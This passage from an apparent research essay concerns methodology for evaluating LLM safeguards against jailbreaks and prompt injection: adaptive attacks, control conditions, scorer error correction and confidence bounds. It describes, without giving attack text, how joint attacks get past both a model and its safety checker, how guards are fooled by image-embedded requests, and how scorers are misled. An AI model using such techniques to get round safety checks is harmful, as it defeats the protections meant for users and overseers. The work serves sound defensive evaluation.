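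A standard attack is a good minimum requirement. If it breaks a defence, nobody needs to design a special attack. If it fails, the defence may still have a weakness that only someone who understands it would look for. Nasr and colleagues broke Circuit Breakers in 100% of cases after giving their attacker the method section of the defence's paper. They used different requests and a different scorer from the test that gave 62%, so the gap between the two results is only suggestive.

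That experiment also suggests a compromise, which is to use the same search procedure for every defence but give it a description of the defence as an input. Much of the adaptation then happens during the search, as it did in Nasr's informed attack on MELON. For DataSentinel, though, Nasr and colleagues had to write a scoring rule that rewarded both returning the key and completing the attacker's task, because a standard rule would have left out the key. Tramèr's conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated looks weaker than it did in 2020, but choosing the right objective still takes someone who understands the defence.

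### What system cards report

Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which it describes new models and the tests it ran, now include success rates over repeated injection attempts. These rates depend heavily on the product. In a coding environment, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts, VentureBeat reports from the model's card. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the second figure by about a quarter, to 57.1%.

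For browser use, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported the share of attempts that succeeded. New safeguards cut this share from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5, but the figure doesn't show how many environments the attacker broke into. If every environment were equally hard and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts at 1.4% would still break into 76% of environments. The successes could also have been concentrated in one or two environments, with nearly all the others safe. Reporting the share of environments broken into would settle which of these is closer to what happened.

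Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results for the newer Claude Opus 5 from Gray Swan's benchmark. The attack success rate was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on this benchmark.

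These repeated attempts are not adaptive, because a failed attempt doesn't change the next one. The benchmark draws on attacks that people wrote earlier in a public competition. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models score below 1% on attacks carried over from the same competition, yet their own search beat every Gemini model they tested.

Anthropic also tests against adaptive attackers, and its June 2026 card lists the results separately for coding, computer use and browser use, along with a live bug bounty. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result is hard to weigh without knowing which model did the attacking and how many tries it had, since Gemini 4 Argon also had a perfect record until a stronger model attacked it.

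### How many tries a real attacker gets

Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computation is needed to break it. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of computation on a cluster of GPUs should not count as secure in the way good encryption does.

One objection is that real attackers can't make unlimited attempts. A company can see what people send to its models and close suspicious accounts. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues during early experiments, even though they had a grant for this kind of research. Someone who plants text on a web page may never see how an agent responds, and so can't use the response to improve the text. A defence that raises the number of tries an attack needs from ten to ten thousand may therefore be worth having.

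But capping the number of queries to the deployed system doesn't limit how much an attacker can search. The attacker trained on Qwen did all its learning without querying the commercial service, and then needed at most 128 tries per request there. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts, or send one injection to a thousand inboxes.

Testers can report a result without settling this disagreement if they plot the share of targets beaten at least once against the number of tries. A developer who blocks accounts after ten suspicious messages can read the curve at ten tries. One who expects a patient attacker can look at the largest number of tries tested and check whether the curve is still rising there.

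For an attack that makes many unrelated tries, Limbach and colleagues give a formula that fills in the smaller budgets. If k of m recorded tries succeeded on a target, the chance that a random selection of n tries includes at least one success is

1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n)

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n tries from m. With 2 successes in 100 tries, a budget of ten would have succeeded 19% of the time. The formula doesn't suit an attack that learns, because the order of the tries then matters. If such an attack first succeeds on its fifteenth and last try, the formula gives it a 7% chance of succeeding with only one, when its actual first try failed. Jain and colleagues instead went back to their saved battles and counted how many the attacker had won by each round.

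Alongside the curve, testers should also report any queries the attacker made on other targets or on copies of the model, and which model did the attacking. If Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks Gemini 4 Argon, the curve would stay at zero up to 150 queries, but it would have reached 13% by then if Argon were the attacker.

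## Controls that show why an attack failed

A weak attacker's failure can make a model look safer than it is, as it did with Gemini 4 Argon. Most testers have no stronger attacker to reveal this, so they need other ways to find out why an attack failed. The defence may be strong, the attack may be weak, or the experiment may be faulty, for example because the scorer misses harmful answers or the attack code contains a bug.

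### Six conditions

A tester can start to separate these explanations by running the same requests, with the same budget and scorer, under six conditions:

1. No defence: the tester switches the checker off and sends the plain requests to a version of the generator without refusal training. For prompt injection, the user simply asks for the attacker's task. A low success rate here means that the model can't do the task or that the scorer doesn't recognise success.
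2. Generator alone: the tester attacks the ordinary generator with the checker still off.
3. Checker alone: the tester attacks the checker and counts how many harmful texts it allows, whatever the generator would have done.
4. Both, with the attack aimed at one: the inputs that the tester made for the generator go through the whole pipeline.
5. Both, with a joint attack: the search tries to make the generator comply and the checker allow the result, on the same input.
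6. The same joint attack with another checker: the tester swaps the checker and runs the search again from the start.

The sixth condition needs a new search because, if the tester only replays inputs made for the old checker, a low success rate may just mean that those inputs don't transfer to the new one.

Which replacement to use depends on the question. Using a checker that earlier attacks have beaten tests whether the joint search can handle two targets at all. Using a separate model that judges harm about as well as the original checker helps to show whether shared weights caused the failure.

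### Five invented results

The table gives invented results for five pipelines. Each figure is the number of harmful requests, out of 100, on which the attack succeeded. The replacement in the last column is a checker that earlier attacks have beaten.

| Pipeline | No defence | Generator alone | Checker alone | Both, attack aimed at generator | Both, joint attack | Joint attack, weak checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
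| A | 96 | 90 | 85 | 2 | 70 | 74 |
| B | 96 | 4 | 85 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 96 | 90 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 73 |
| D | 96 | 90 | 85 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 96 | 90 | 85 | 2 | 3 | 74 |

A developer who tested only with an attack aimed at the generator would report a success rate of 1% or 2% for all five.

Pipeline A shows the pattern Brown and colleagues found with Vicuna. The checker stops attacks that ignore it, but the joint attack succeeds on 70 requests, almost as many as with the weak checker. This doesn't show that the checker failed because it shares the generator's weights. To test that, the developer would swap in a separate model and attack it alone and in the pipeline. If the separate model was as easy to beat alone as the original checker, but much harder to beat together with the generator, shared weights would be a likely explanation.

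In pipeline B the generator refuses nearly everything, so the low joint rate gives no information about the checker. The tests of SelfGrader on Qwen3.5 9B had the same problem. The developer has to find an attack that still works on the generator, or test the checker with a generator that is easier to attack.

Pipeline C gives the best evidence for a strong checker. The joint attack succeeds on 73 requests with the weak checker, so the search can pursue two goals at once. It succeeds on only 2 with the original checker, so that checker is what stops it. However, the 3 successes against the checker alone might only mean that this kind of attack is poorly suited to this checker.

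All five pipelines have 96 successes with no defence. If that figure were 20, the other columns would be hard to interpret, because 18% against the full pipeline would be close to the most any attack could achieve.

### Beaten separately but not together

In pipelines D and E, an attacker can beat the generator on 90 requests and the checker on 85, but the joint attack succeeds on only 3. The two rates can't be multiplied to predict about 76 joint successes, because each rate came from different inputs. There may be no input that beats both, because the harmful answer might require wording that the checker always recognises.

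The last column shows why the developer of pipeline D can't claim this yet. The joint attack also fails with a checker that other attacks have already beaten, so the search probably can't handle two targets. For pipeline E the same search works with the weak checker, which makes a real conflict between the two goals more plausible. Several further steps should come before anyone calls pipeline E robust:

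- The tester records both outcomes for every candidate input. If 88 of the best candidates make the generator comply but only 5 get past the checker, the search is neglecting the checker and its objective needs a different balance.
- The tester starts new searches from inputs that already beat one component, and tries other ways of combining the two goals. Brown's results with Vicuna depended heavily on the method.
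- The tester tries an unrelated kind of attack, preferably including people who know the design.
- Someone with no stake in the defence repeats the attempt.

Even then, the result covers only the attacks and budgets that the testers tried. A low joint rate does not by itself show that the two goals conflict, because a wrongly aimed attack can also produce one. Derya and Sunar attributed their detector's results to such a conflict, but their attack may have been aimed wrongly.

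### Whether success rises when it should

Some checks compare an attack with stronger and weaker versions of itself. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to double the number of search steps and see whether the success rate goes up. If it does, the original search was too short. More access should also never lower an attacker's success rate, since an attacker who has the model's weights can always ignore them. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this input by input, because an average can hide inputs on which only the attacker with less access succeeded. In SelfDefend's tests, the attacker with more access did worse even on average.

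For images, testers can also remove the limit on how much the attack may change the picture. An attack with no limit could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so it should succeed every time. If it doesn't, the tester is applying the attack incorrectly. A jailbreak usually has no such limit to remove, because the attacker can already send any text.

Testers can weaken the defence to help find out why an attack failed. Carlini and colleagues suggest showing that a defence is vulnerable when its settings are wrong, and attacking a version with the protective parts removed. If a checker produces a score, the tester can raise the blocking threshold in steps and run the joint attack on the generator and checker at each step. The attack's success rate should rise until the checker allows everything, and should then be close to the rate against the generator alone. If it stays near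 zero even then, the fault lies in the joint attack or the test code.

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, trained a small guard model to resist one type of attack. The training cut the success rate of held-out attacks from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. A search that used the trained guard's score as feedback still beat the guard on 47 of 50 items. This shows that holding some attacks out of training doesn't make a test adaptive. The figures are for the guard alone, so they don't give a joint success rate.

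### Planting a weakness on purpose

A tester can also check an attack by giving it a defence with a known weakness. If the attack can't find the weakness, its failure against the real defence means little. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into a standard test for image classifiers. For each test image, it has four steps:

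1. Make two groups of altered copies, one well inside the limit on changes and the other exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the whole defended classifier except its last layer, and train a new last layer to give the two groups different labels.
3. Confirm that the new layer separates the groups perfectly, or skip the image. Every copy at the limit is now a permitted alteration that changes the label.
4. Run the original attack on the rebuilt classifier and record whether it finds any such alteration.

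An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of those evaluations failed.

Nobody had yet broken two of the 11 defences. For one of them, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The researchers found in the code that part of the network kept changing during the attack when it should have stayed fixed. They corrected this and raised the number of search steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the planted weakness every time, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to 1% or less.

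The other unbroken defence had a detector, so it needs a more careful test. The researchers first plant an alteration that changes the label and escapes the detector. But the detector may flag few images in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could pass by luck. In a second, inverted test, the attack has to find an alteration that the detector flags. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests.

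The original attack on this defence succeeded in 26% of cases on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. The code confirmed that this attack ignored the detector. A new attack aimed at both parts of the defence succeeded in 99% of cases and lowered its accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

The planted weakness must not be too easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also try about as many random alterations as the attack has queries. They suggest starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random alterations do much worse. For one defence, random alterations succeeded more than 75% of the time, and a flawed evaluation passed the test.

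A second flawed evaluation passed the planted test for another reason. The attack worked, but the testers had set it to move images away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted test couldn't reveal this because the rebuilt classifier is always right before the attack. The test can also fail an attack that is good enough in practice, since four of the improved attacks scored below 95% and still broke the real defences. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust a claim of robustness, but it doesn't show that the defence is weak.

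A tester could adapt the idea to a self-check, for example by choosing a secret list of ordinary words and lowering the checker's harm score slightly for each one in the text. The tester then confirms by hand that, for every request, at least one input containing enough of these words gets a harmful answer past the checker. The reduction has to be gradual, because a single password that bypassed the checker would give the search no feedback until it found the word. If the joint attack can't find this weakness, its failure against the unaltered checker is poor evidence that the checker is strong.

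### Signs that a search has gone wrong

The planted test shows that an attack is too weak, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six signs that a program can detect during or after a gradient search. The last column below gives a rough equivalent of each for an attack on a language-model pipeline.

| Sign | Usual cause | Equivalent in a pipeline test |
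|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or unavailable | The search has no direction to follow | Every failed candidate gets the same score |
| Tiny changes to the input make the loss jump | Randomness or an uneven defence misleads the search | The same input succeeds on one run and fails on the next |
| The search found a successful input but returned a failed one | A bug in the attack code | The logs contain a success that the final count omits |
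| The loss was still improving at the end | Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | The curve of targets beaten is still rising |
| The input beats a stand-in but not the full defence | The attack leaves out part of the defence | The input beats the generator but not the pipeline |
| The attack fails even with no limit on changes | The search is stuck | The joint attack fails even when the checker allows everything |

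The third sign is a bug that Pintor and colleagues found in the four most widely used Python libraries for attacking image classifiers. The search returned its last image even if an earlier one had already fooled the model.

The fifth sign is the most likely to appear in tests of a checker. One image defence compressed each picture before classifying it, which made the gradient unavailable. Its developers attacked the classifier without the compression, then tried those images on the full defence. For 78% of the images, the attack worked against the classifier but not the full defence. When Pintor's team included an approximation of the compression in the search, accuracy under attack fell from 74% to 1% or less.

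Another defence had an extra label for images it rejected. The original attack sometimes moved an image into this "rejected" category and could not get it out. A longer search that avoided the category reduced accuracy from 75% to 3%. An attack on a pipeline could get stuck in a similar way if every change that helps with the generator is also blocked.

Pintor and colleagues say that an attack showing none of the signs may still be weaker than another attack, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs. A sign doesn't prove that a defence is weak either. The researchers attacked six published classifiers with two standard attacks, and the sixth sign appeared for every classifier on at least two of ten images. Those two attacks are therefore an unreliable test of the six classifiers, and a better attack might or might not lower their scores.

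### Errors on both sides of one evaluation

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a 2024 defence for image classifiers, makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) ran the planted-weakness test on the original attack, which passed only 60% of the time. This gave them reason to doubt the defence's results before they had broken the defence.

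The researchers suspected that the attack had failed because of the rule that combines the layers' predictions, so they replaced the rule with a simple average. The attack then became much more successful. The rule might have been providing real protection or merely making good attacks hard to find. To decide which, the researchers tested the full defence on the images that had beaten the simplified version. Many of these images beat the full defence too, so the rule had mainly made such images hard to find.

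The table shows how accuracy under attack on two standard image datasets fell as the attack improved. The developers had tested their defence with AutoAttack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Longer gradient search | 54% | 35% |
| Search on the simplified version, tried on the full defence | 33% | 22% |
| Same, averaging over the defence's random noise | 28% | 20% |
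| Same, with more steps and a better objective | 11% | 14% |

An earlier version of this evaluation had reported that accuracy fell to almost zero, which was also wrong. Fort (2025), who had helped to develop the defence, explains the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Fort tried to reproduce the attack and got inconsistent results. The rules allowed each colour value in the image to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255, but the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied that limit to the change from the previous round's image instead of the original. The total change reached about 16 after two rounds and 31 after four, and could grow to 160.

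The first evaluators acknowledged and corrected the bug. With the proper limit, Fort measured accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This preliminary figure was for a larger version of the defence, so it doesn't contradict the 14%. The first attack had made the defence look weaker than it was, although the developers had also overstated its strength.

To prevent a repeat, Zhang and colleagues had the attack program save its final images to disk, and a separate program tested those images against the original defence and data. Testers of a pipeline can do the same with text, using a second program that shares no code with the attack. It sends each saved input to an unmodified pipeline in a new conversation and applies the limits in the threat model. This would catch an attack that used an outdated copy of the checker's prompt, exceeded the message length or relied on earlier messages that a real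 attacker couldn't have inserted.

### Which part refused

The success rate doesn't show which component of a pipeline stopped an attack. Anyone who runs the pipeline can usually tell from the saved responses, because a blocked request gets a fixed message and the model's own refusals are worded differently.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) made this count in *0%, 45%, or 99%* for WildGuard, a separate safety classifier that reads only text. WildGuard screened inputs for two open models that accept both text and images. Its share of refusals is the number of requests it blocked divided by the total number that it or the model refused. The table gives results per 100 harmful requests.

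| What the guard read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two situations can occur in deployment, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the plain version. A tester can create the third by accident, since the benchmark stores the plain request and the test code may pass it to the guard. Attack success was between 25% and 48% when the guard read what the attacker had sent, and 1% when it read the plain request. A reader would probably take the 1% as a sign of a better guard.

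Measuring how much harm the guard prevents requires a comparison with no guard, not just the guard's share of refusals, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. When the guard read the disguised requests, it blocked 28 to 30 in every 100, but adding it lowered attack success by only 9 to 20 percentage points.

The comparison also needs a model that the attack works on. Without a guard, one of the other models the researchers tested gave harmful answers to only 3% of plain text requests and 6% of requests in images, so a guard could make little difference. Pixtral 12B without a guard gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in images. Two text-only guards left that rate at 59% and 61%, while a guard that could read images cut it to 2%.

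The same study also tests ECSO, a self-check in which the model answers, judges whether its answer is harmful and, if so, writes a new one from a text description of the image. ECSO lowered attack success by 8 to 38 points when its later steps received the plain request. When they received what the attacker actually sent, the changes ranged from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise, and none was statistically significant.

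Zhang and colleagues expected the judging step to explain the difference, so they gave the plain request to one step at a time. Giving it to the judging step changed attack success by at most 4 points in either direction. Giving it to the step that writes the new answer lowered success by 18 and 26 points in the two settings where the full effect was large. Most of the apparent benefit in those settings therefore came from asking the model a different, undisguised question rather than from its ability to recognise harm in its own answer.

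The researchers traced the problem to test code that has a single field for the prompt and so can't separate the attacker's text from the benchmark's. They looked at four other sets of test code and one benchmark and found features that could lead to the same mistake, but they found no published results that the mistake had inflated. A tester can avoid the mistake by storing the two texts separately and logging exactly what the checker received.

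### Harmless requests and inert text

To find out what the checker reacted to when it blocked an attack, a tester can send harmful and harmless requests in three forms: alone, with the attack text, and with inert text. The inert text matches the attack text in length and general appearance but was not produced by a search.

| Request | Nothing added | Inert text added | Attack text added |
|---|---|---|---|
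| Harmful | Basic detection rate | Effect of length and clutter on detection | Effect of the attack |
| Harmless | False alarms in ordinary use | False alarms from length and clutter | False alarms from the attack text |

If inert text gets as many harmful requests past the checker as the attack text does, the search has contributed nothing, and any long or cluttered message might work. If the attack text does worse than inert text, the objective is probably wrong. In SelfGrader, a suffix meant to fool Llama Guard made the attack less successful, and testing an inert suffix of the same length would have shown whether the extra text or the search was responsible.

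Testing a checker on harmless requests shows whether it is responding to harm. Three of Brown's checkers flagged every harmless request that had an optimised suffix, so they may have been reacting to the suffix.

Controls can also help explain the opposite result, in which a checker blocks nothing. When Zhang and colleagues put requests into images, the two text-only guards blocked none of 100 harmful requests, none of 100 harmless requests that looked suspicious and none of 100 ordinary ones. The results for the harmless requests make it clear that the guards' verdicts had nothing to do with the content, which never reached them. A test with only harmful requests would have made this look like very poor detection.

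Testing with harmless requests also reveals a defence that scores well by refusing everything. With Google's Gemini models, the setting with the lowest attack success in the study also refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

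## Scoring success and stating uncertainty

All of these controls compare attack success rates, so they depend on a scorer that correctly identifies successful attacks. An attack succeeds when the output the pipeline delivers achieves the attacker's goal. In a prompt injection, this output is often an action, such as an email the agent actually sent, and a short program can usually confirm it.

Jailbreaks are harder to score, because someone has to decide how much an answer must achieve to count as a success. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish answers that break the developer's policy, merely don't refuse, give useful help or complete the task. They translated 50 harmful requests into less common languages and sent them to Vicuna. A scorer that checked for refusal words counted a success on every request. The researchers read one response to each request and found that 31 of the 50 had only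 translated the request back into English.

The right definition of success also depends on the harm. A threatening letter is harmful as it stands, but instructions for a weapon have to be correct to help anyone. Few scorers check whether they are correct. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested jailbreaks meant to get commercial models to help with weapons and cyberattacks. Its scorers required specific, usable detail on the attacker's own topic, but did not check whether the detail was accurate.

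### Keeping the scorer separate from the checker

Suppose a developer uses the same model and prompt to check answers and to score the attack. The checker lets an answer through only if it judges the answer harmless. The scorer then makes the same judgement and records the attack as a failure. Apart from random variation between the two calls, the measured attack success rate will be 0% whatever the attacker does, and an input that fools the checker will be recorded as safe.

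The scorer should be a person or a different model from the checker. A scorer with the same weights as the checker is likely to make many of the same mistakes, and a new prompt only partly fixes this. The scorer should read the delivered output alongside the plain request, which the checker must never see. It should not read the attacker's wording of the request, so that the attacker's text can reach it only through the output.

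The scorer should also be separate from any model that guides the attack. A search that optimises for a scorer's ratings may find outputs that the scorer wrongly counts as successes, which would overstate the attack's success rate. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3 30B both to help run two of their attacks and to score the results, and they warn that this may have affected their figures.

### From recorded success to true success

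*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four scorers with human labels on 596 model outputs. *Precision* is the share of recorded successes that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful outputs that the scorer records as successes. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, trained for this task, had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general models, prompted to answer yes or no, had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65.

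To work out what these errors do to a success rate, a tester also needs the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless outputs that the scorer records as successes. The recorded rate is then

recorded rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If an attack truly succeeds 20% of the time and there are no false positives, the measured success rate would be 1.2% using the prompted model with the lowest recall and 13% using the one with the highest. Gao's figures imply that 270 outputs were harmful and 326 harmless, which is enough to calculate the false-positive rates and include them in the example.

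| Scorer | Recall | False-positive rate | Recorded when 20% truly succeed | Recorded when none succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16.0% | 32% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 12.6% | 23% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Phi-3.5-mini's estimate is close to the true 20% only because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. Against a perfect defence, it would still count 13% of attacks as successful.

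The three prompted models were small and dated from 2024, and Gao did not tune the prompt, so their recall is a poor guide to what a good scorer can do now. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested the HarmBench classifier and five published scoring methods, running the five on a newer model with 27 billion parameters. The best method, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It matched human judgements on 92.3% of 400 outputs and had a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Methods that used a single overall verdict did worse. On a second set of 330 outputs without refusals, one of them matched human judgements 85.5% of the time, when labelling every attack a failure would have matched 78%. More than a third of the attacks that this method scored as successes had failed.

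### Correcting the recorded rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (recorded rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, with a confidence interval that also accounts for the limited number of human labels. Suppose the HarmBench classifier records 176 successes in 1,000 outputs from a pipeline. With the error rates from Gao's sample, the estimated true rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 7%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample, so scoring more outputs with the classifier would hardly narrow the interval.

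When success is rare, it is better to have people read all 176 flagged outputs. They would find about 20 harmful ones and remove the false positives. They should also read a random sample of the other 824 to estimate how many successes the scorer missed.

Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the recorded rate by the scorer's precision. This can greatly overstate the rate for a strong defence, because precision depends on how common harmful outputs are, and they made up 45% of Gao's sample. In the example above, multiplying 17.6% by 0.835 gives 14.7%, but the true rate is 2%.

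### Scorers under attack

The correction assumes that the scorer errs at the same rate on attacked outputs as on the labelled sample. Gao tested this by adding harmless framing around harmful outputs that each scorer had correctly recognised. Putting one sentence of refusal before the harmful text changed the prompted models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. The refusal sentence had almost no effect on the trained classifier, but a gradient-based search with access to the classifier's weights changed its verdict on 21 of 30 outputs. An attacker who gets the generator to write text aimed at an output checker may therefore also mislead the scorer by accident, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.

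Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, ran five kinds of attack on four open models and kept only the outputs that one automated scorer had counted as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these outputs and judged 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper gives these counts but appears to have swapped the percentages.) Four other scorers did little better than guessing on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, had agreed with people on 90% of outputs in Gao's test, but in this study it agreed on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests.

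The selection explains part of this fall. Schwinn and colleagues kept only outputs that one scorer had already marked as successful attacks, which left out the plain refusals that nearly any scorer gets right. Their result applies to disputed outputs and doesn't mean that scorers do no better than chance on all outputs. Against a strong defence, though, a few disputed outputs may determine the whole success rate. A vote among scorers is not a reliable remedy, because on some requests the scorers were almost unanimous and wrong.

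How researchers choose outputs for human labelling also determines which error rates they can measure. Timm's team checked their scorers on 600 outputs and reported that the scorers missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. All the successful jailbreaks came from a sample of 400 outputs, about half of which the scorers had flagged. People found successful jailbreaks in 58 of the 206 outputs that the scorers had rejected. If the scorers had flagged only 10% of all outputs, and the proportions of successes among flagged and rejected outputs had stayed the same, they would have missed roughly 70% of the successes.

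*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a mistake in the assumed error rates shifts the corrected estimate in proportion to 1/J, where J is recall minus the false-positive rate. For the HarmBench classifier, J is 0.81, so when success is rare, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate moves the corrected estimate by about 1.2 points. For Qwen2.5 3B, J is 0.05 and the same error moves the estimate by about 19 points. Comparisons between two systems are especially fragile. In one of the paper's tests, on biology questions, the scorer's error rates differed between two models, and applying one set of error rates to both ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence.

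A tester who compares a pipeline with and without its checker could also overstate the checker's benefit by measuring the scorer's recall only on the undefended generator's answers. The checker removes the outputs that are easiest to recognise as harmful, so the scorer will probably miss a larger share of the harmful outputs that remain. People therefore need to label outputs from both conditions.

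### What zero successes shows

Suppose 100 independent attacks all fail. If each had a chance p of success, the chance of all 100 failing would be (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%. For larger numbers of attacks, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attacks.

The bound applies only to successes that the scorer would detect. If the scorer's recall is 5.9%, zero recorded successes in 100 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of 50%.

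The upper bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the tested attacks. Timm and colleagues combined 67 known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five subject areas. They found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the upper bound is about 0.3% of random combinations. But the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 universal attacks could still exist.

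Results for two other models show how much the method of choosing attacks matters. An experienced tester put together another 500 attacks from the same techniques.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |

When an attacker searches, its tries are even less like random draws, because each depends on the results of earlier ones. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker without a memory won none of 36 battles. Treating these as independent trials gives an upper bound of 8% on the win rate, yet the attacker with a memory won 36% of its battles. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against the live model, so their zeros are weak evidence of how an adaptive attacker would do.

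### Attempts, targets and repeated runs

Success per attempt and success per target need separate treatment, because a scorer's false positives accumulate over many attempts on one target. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a scorer with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors would record a success on 39.5% of targets after 50 failed attempts on each. A tester therefore can't use error rates measured on single outputs to correct a success rate per target. Having a person confirm at least one success on every target counted as beaten is safer.

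Nguyen's team also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, all three of their scorers recorded a 0% success rate. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one recorded success was 100% using a check for refusal words, 80% using a trained classifier and 50% using a prompted model. An informal reading by hand gave 42%. Repetition alone therefore produced real successes, but the refusal-word check and the classifier greatly overstated how many.

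False positives in scoring most inflate the success rates of attacks that make thousands of attempts. One attack in Schwinn's study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the outputs that a scorer rates as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest recorded success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

Repeated attempts on one target are also *clustered*, meaning their results tend to be alike. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests, and the attack always works on five requests and never on the others. The success rate per attempt is 5%. The repeats add no information, so the tester has only 100 independent results, and the 95% interval should be 2.2% to 11.2%. Treating the attempts as 1,000 independent trials would give an interval of 3.8% to 6.5%, which is too narrow.

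One way to handle clustering is to resample whole requests. The tester draws 100 requests at random, allowing the same one to come up more than once, and recalculates the rate from all the attempts on each. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, combines this method with the correction for scorer errors. Each draw resamples whole papers and varies the scorer's estimated recall and false-positive rate. If the recorded rate is below the false-positive rate, the corrected estimate would be negative, so the researchers set it to zero.

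None of this accounts for luck in the search. When testers use one optimised suffix for every request, all the results depend on a single search. The best of Brown's three suffixes for Llama 2 succeeded on 44% of requests, which would give an interval of 35% to 54%, but the worst succeeded on only 20%. Testers need to repeat the complete search several times and report every run.

### Thresholds and the cost to honest users

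A checker that produces a score needs a threshold for blocking, and a scorer may need one for counting a success. Testers should fix both before the final attack. If the developer changes the blocking threshold after seeing the results, the attack no longer counts as adaptive. Raising the scorer's threshold can lower the reported success rate without making the pipeline safer.

Reports should give every attack success rate alongside the share of harmless requests that the checker blocks at the same threshold. Suppose a strict threshold allows 1% of attacks and blocks 20% of harmless requests, while a lenient one allows 30% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless requests. A report that quotes the two 1% figures together describes a system that nobody can deploy, because the figures come from different thresholds.

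Sampling error applies to harmless requests too. If a checker blocks none of 100 harmless requests, its true rate of wrongful blocking could still be 3%, which would mean 30,000 wrongly blocked requests a day for a service that handles a million. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a developer would need to test about 6,000 harmless requests with none blocked. The report should also give the share of ordinary tasks that users can still complete, because a defence can make answers worse without blocking them.

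### What a report must state

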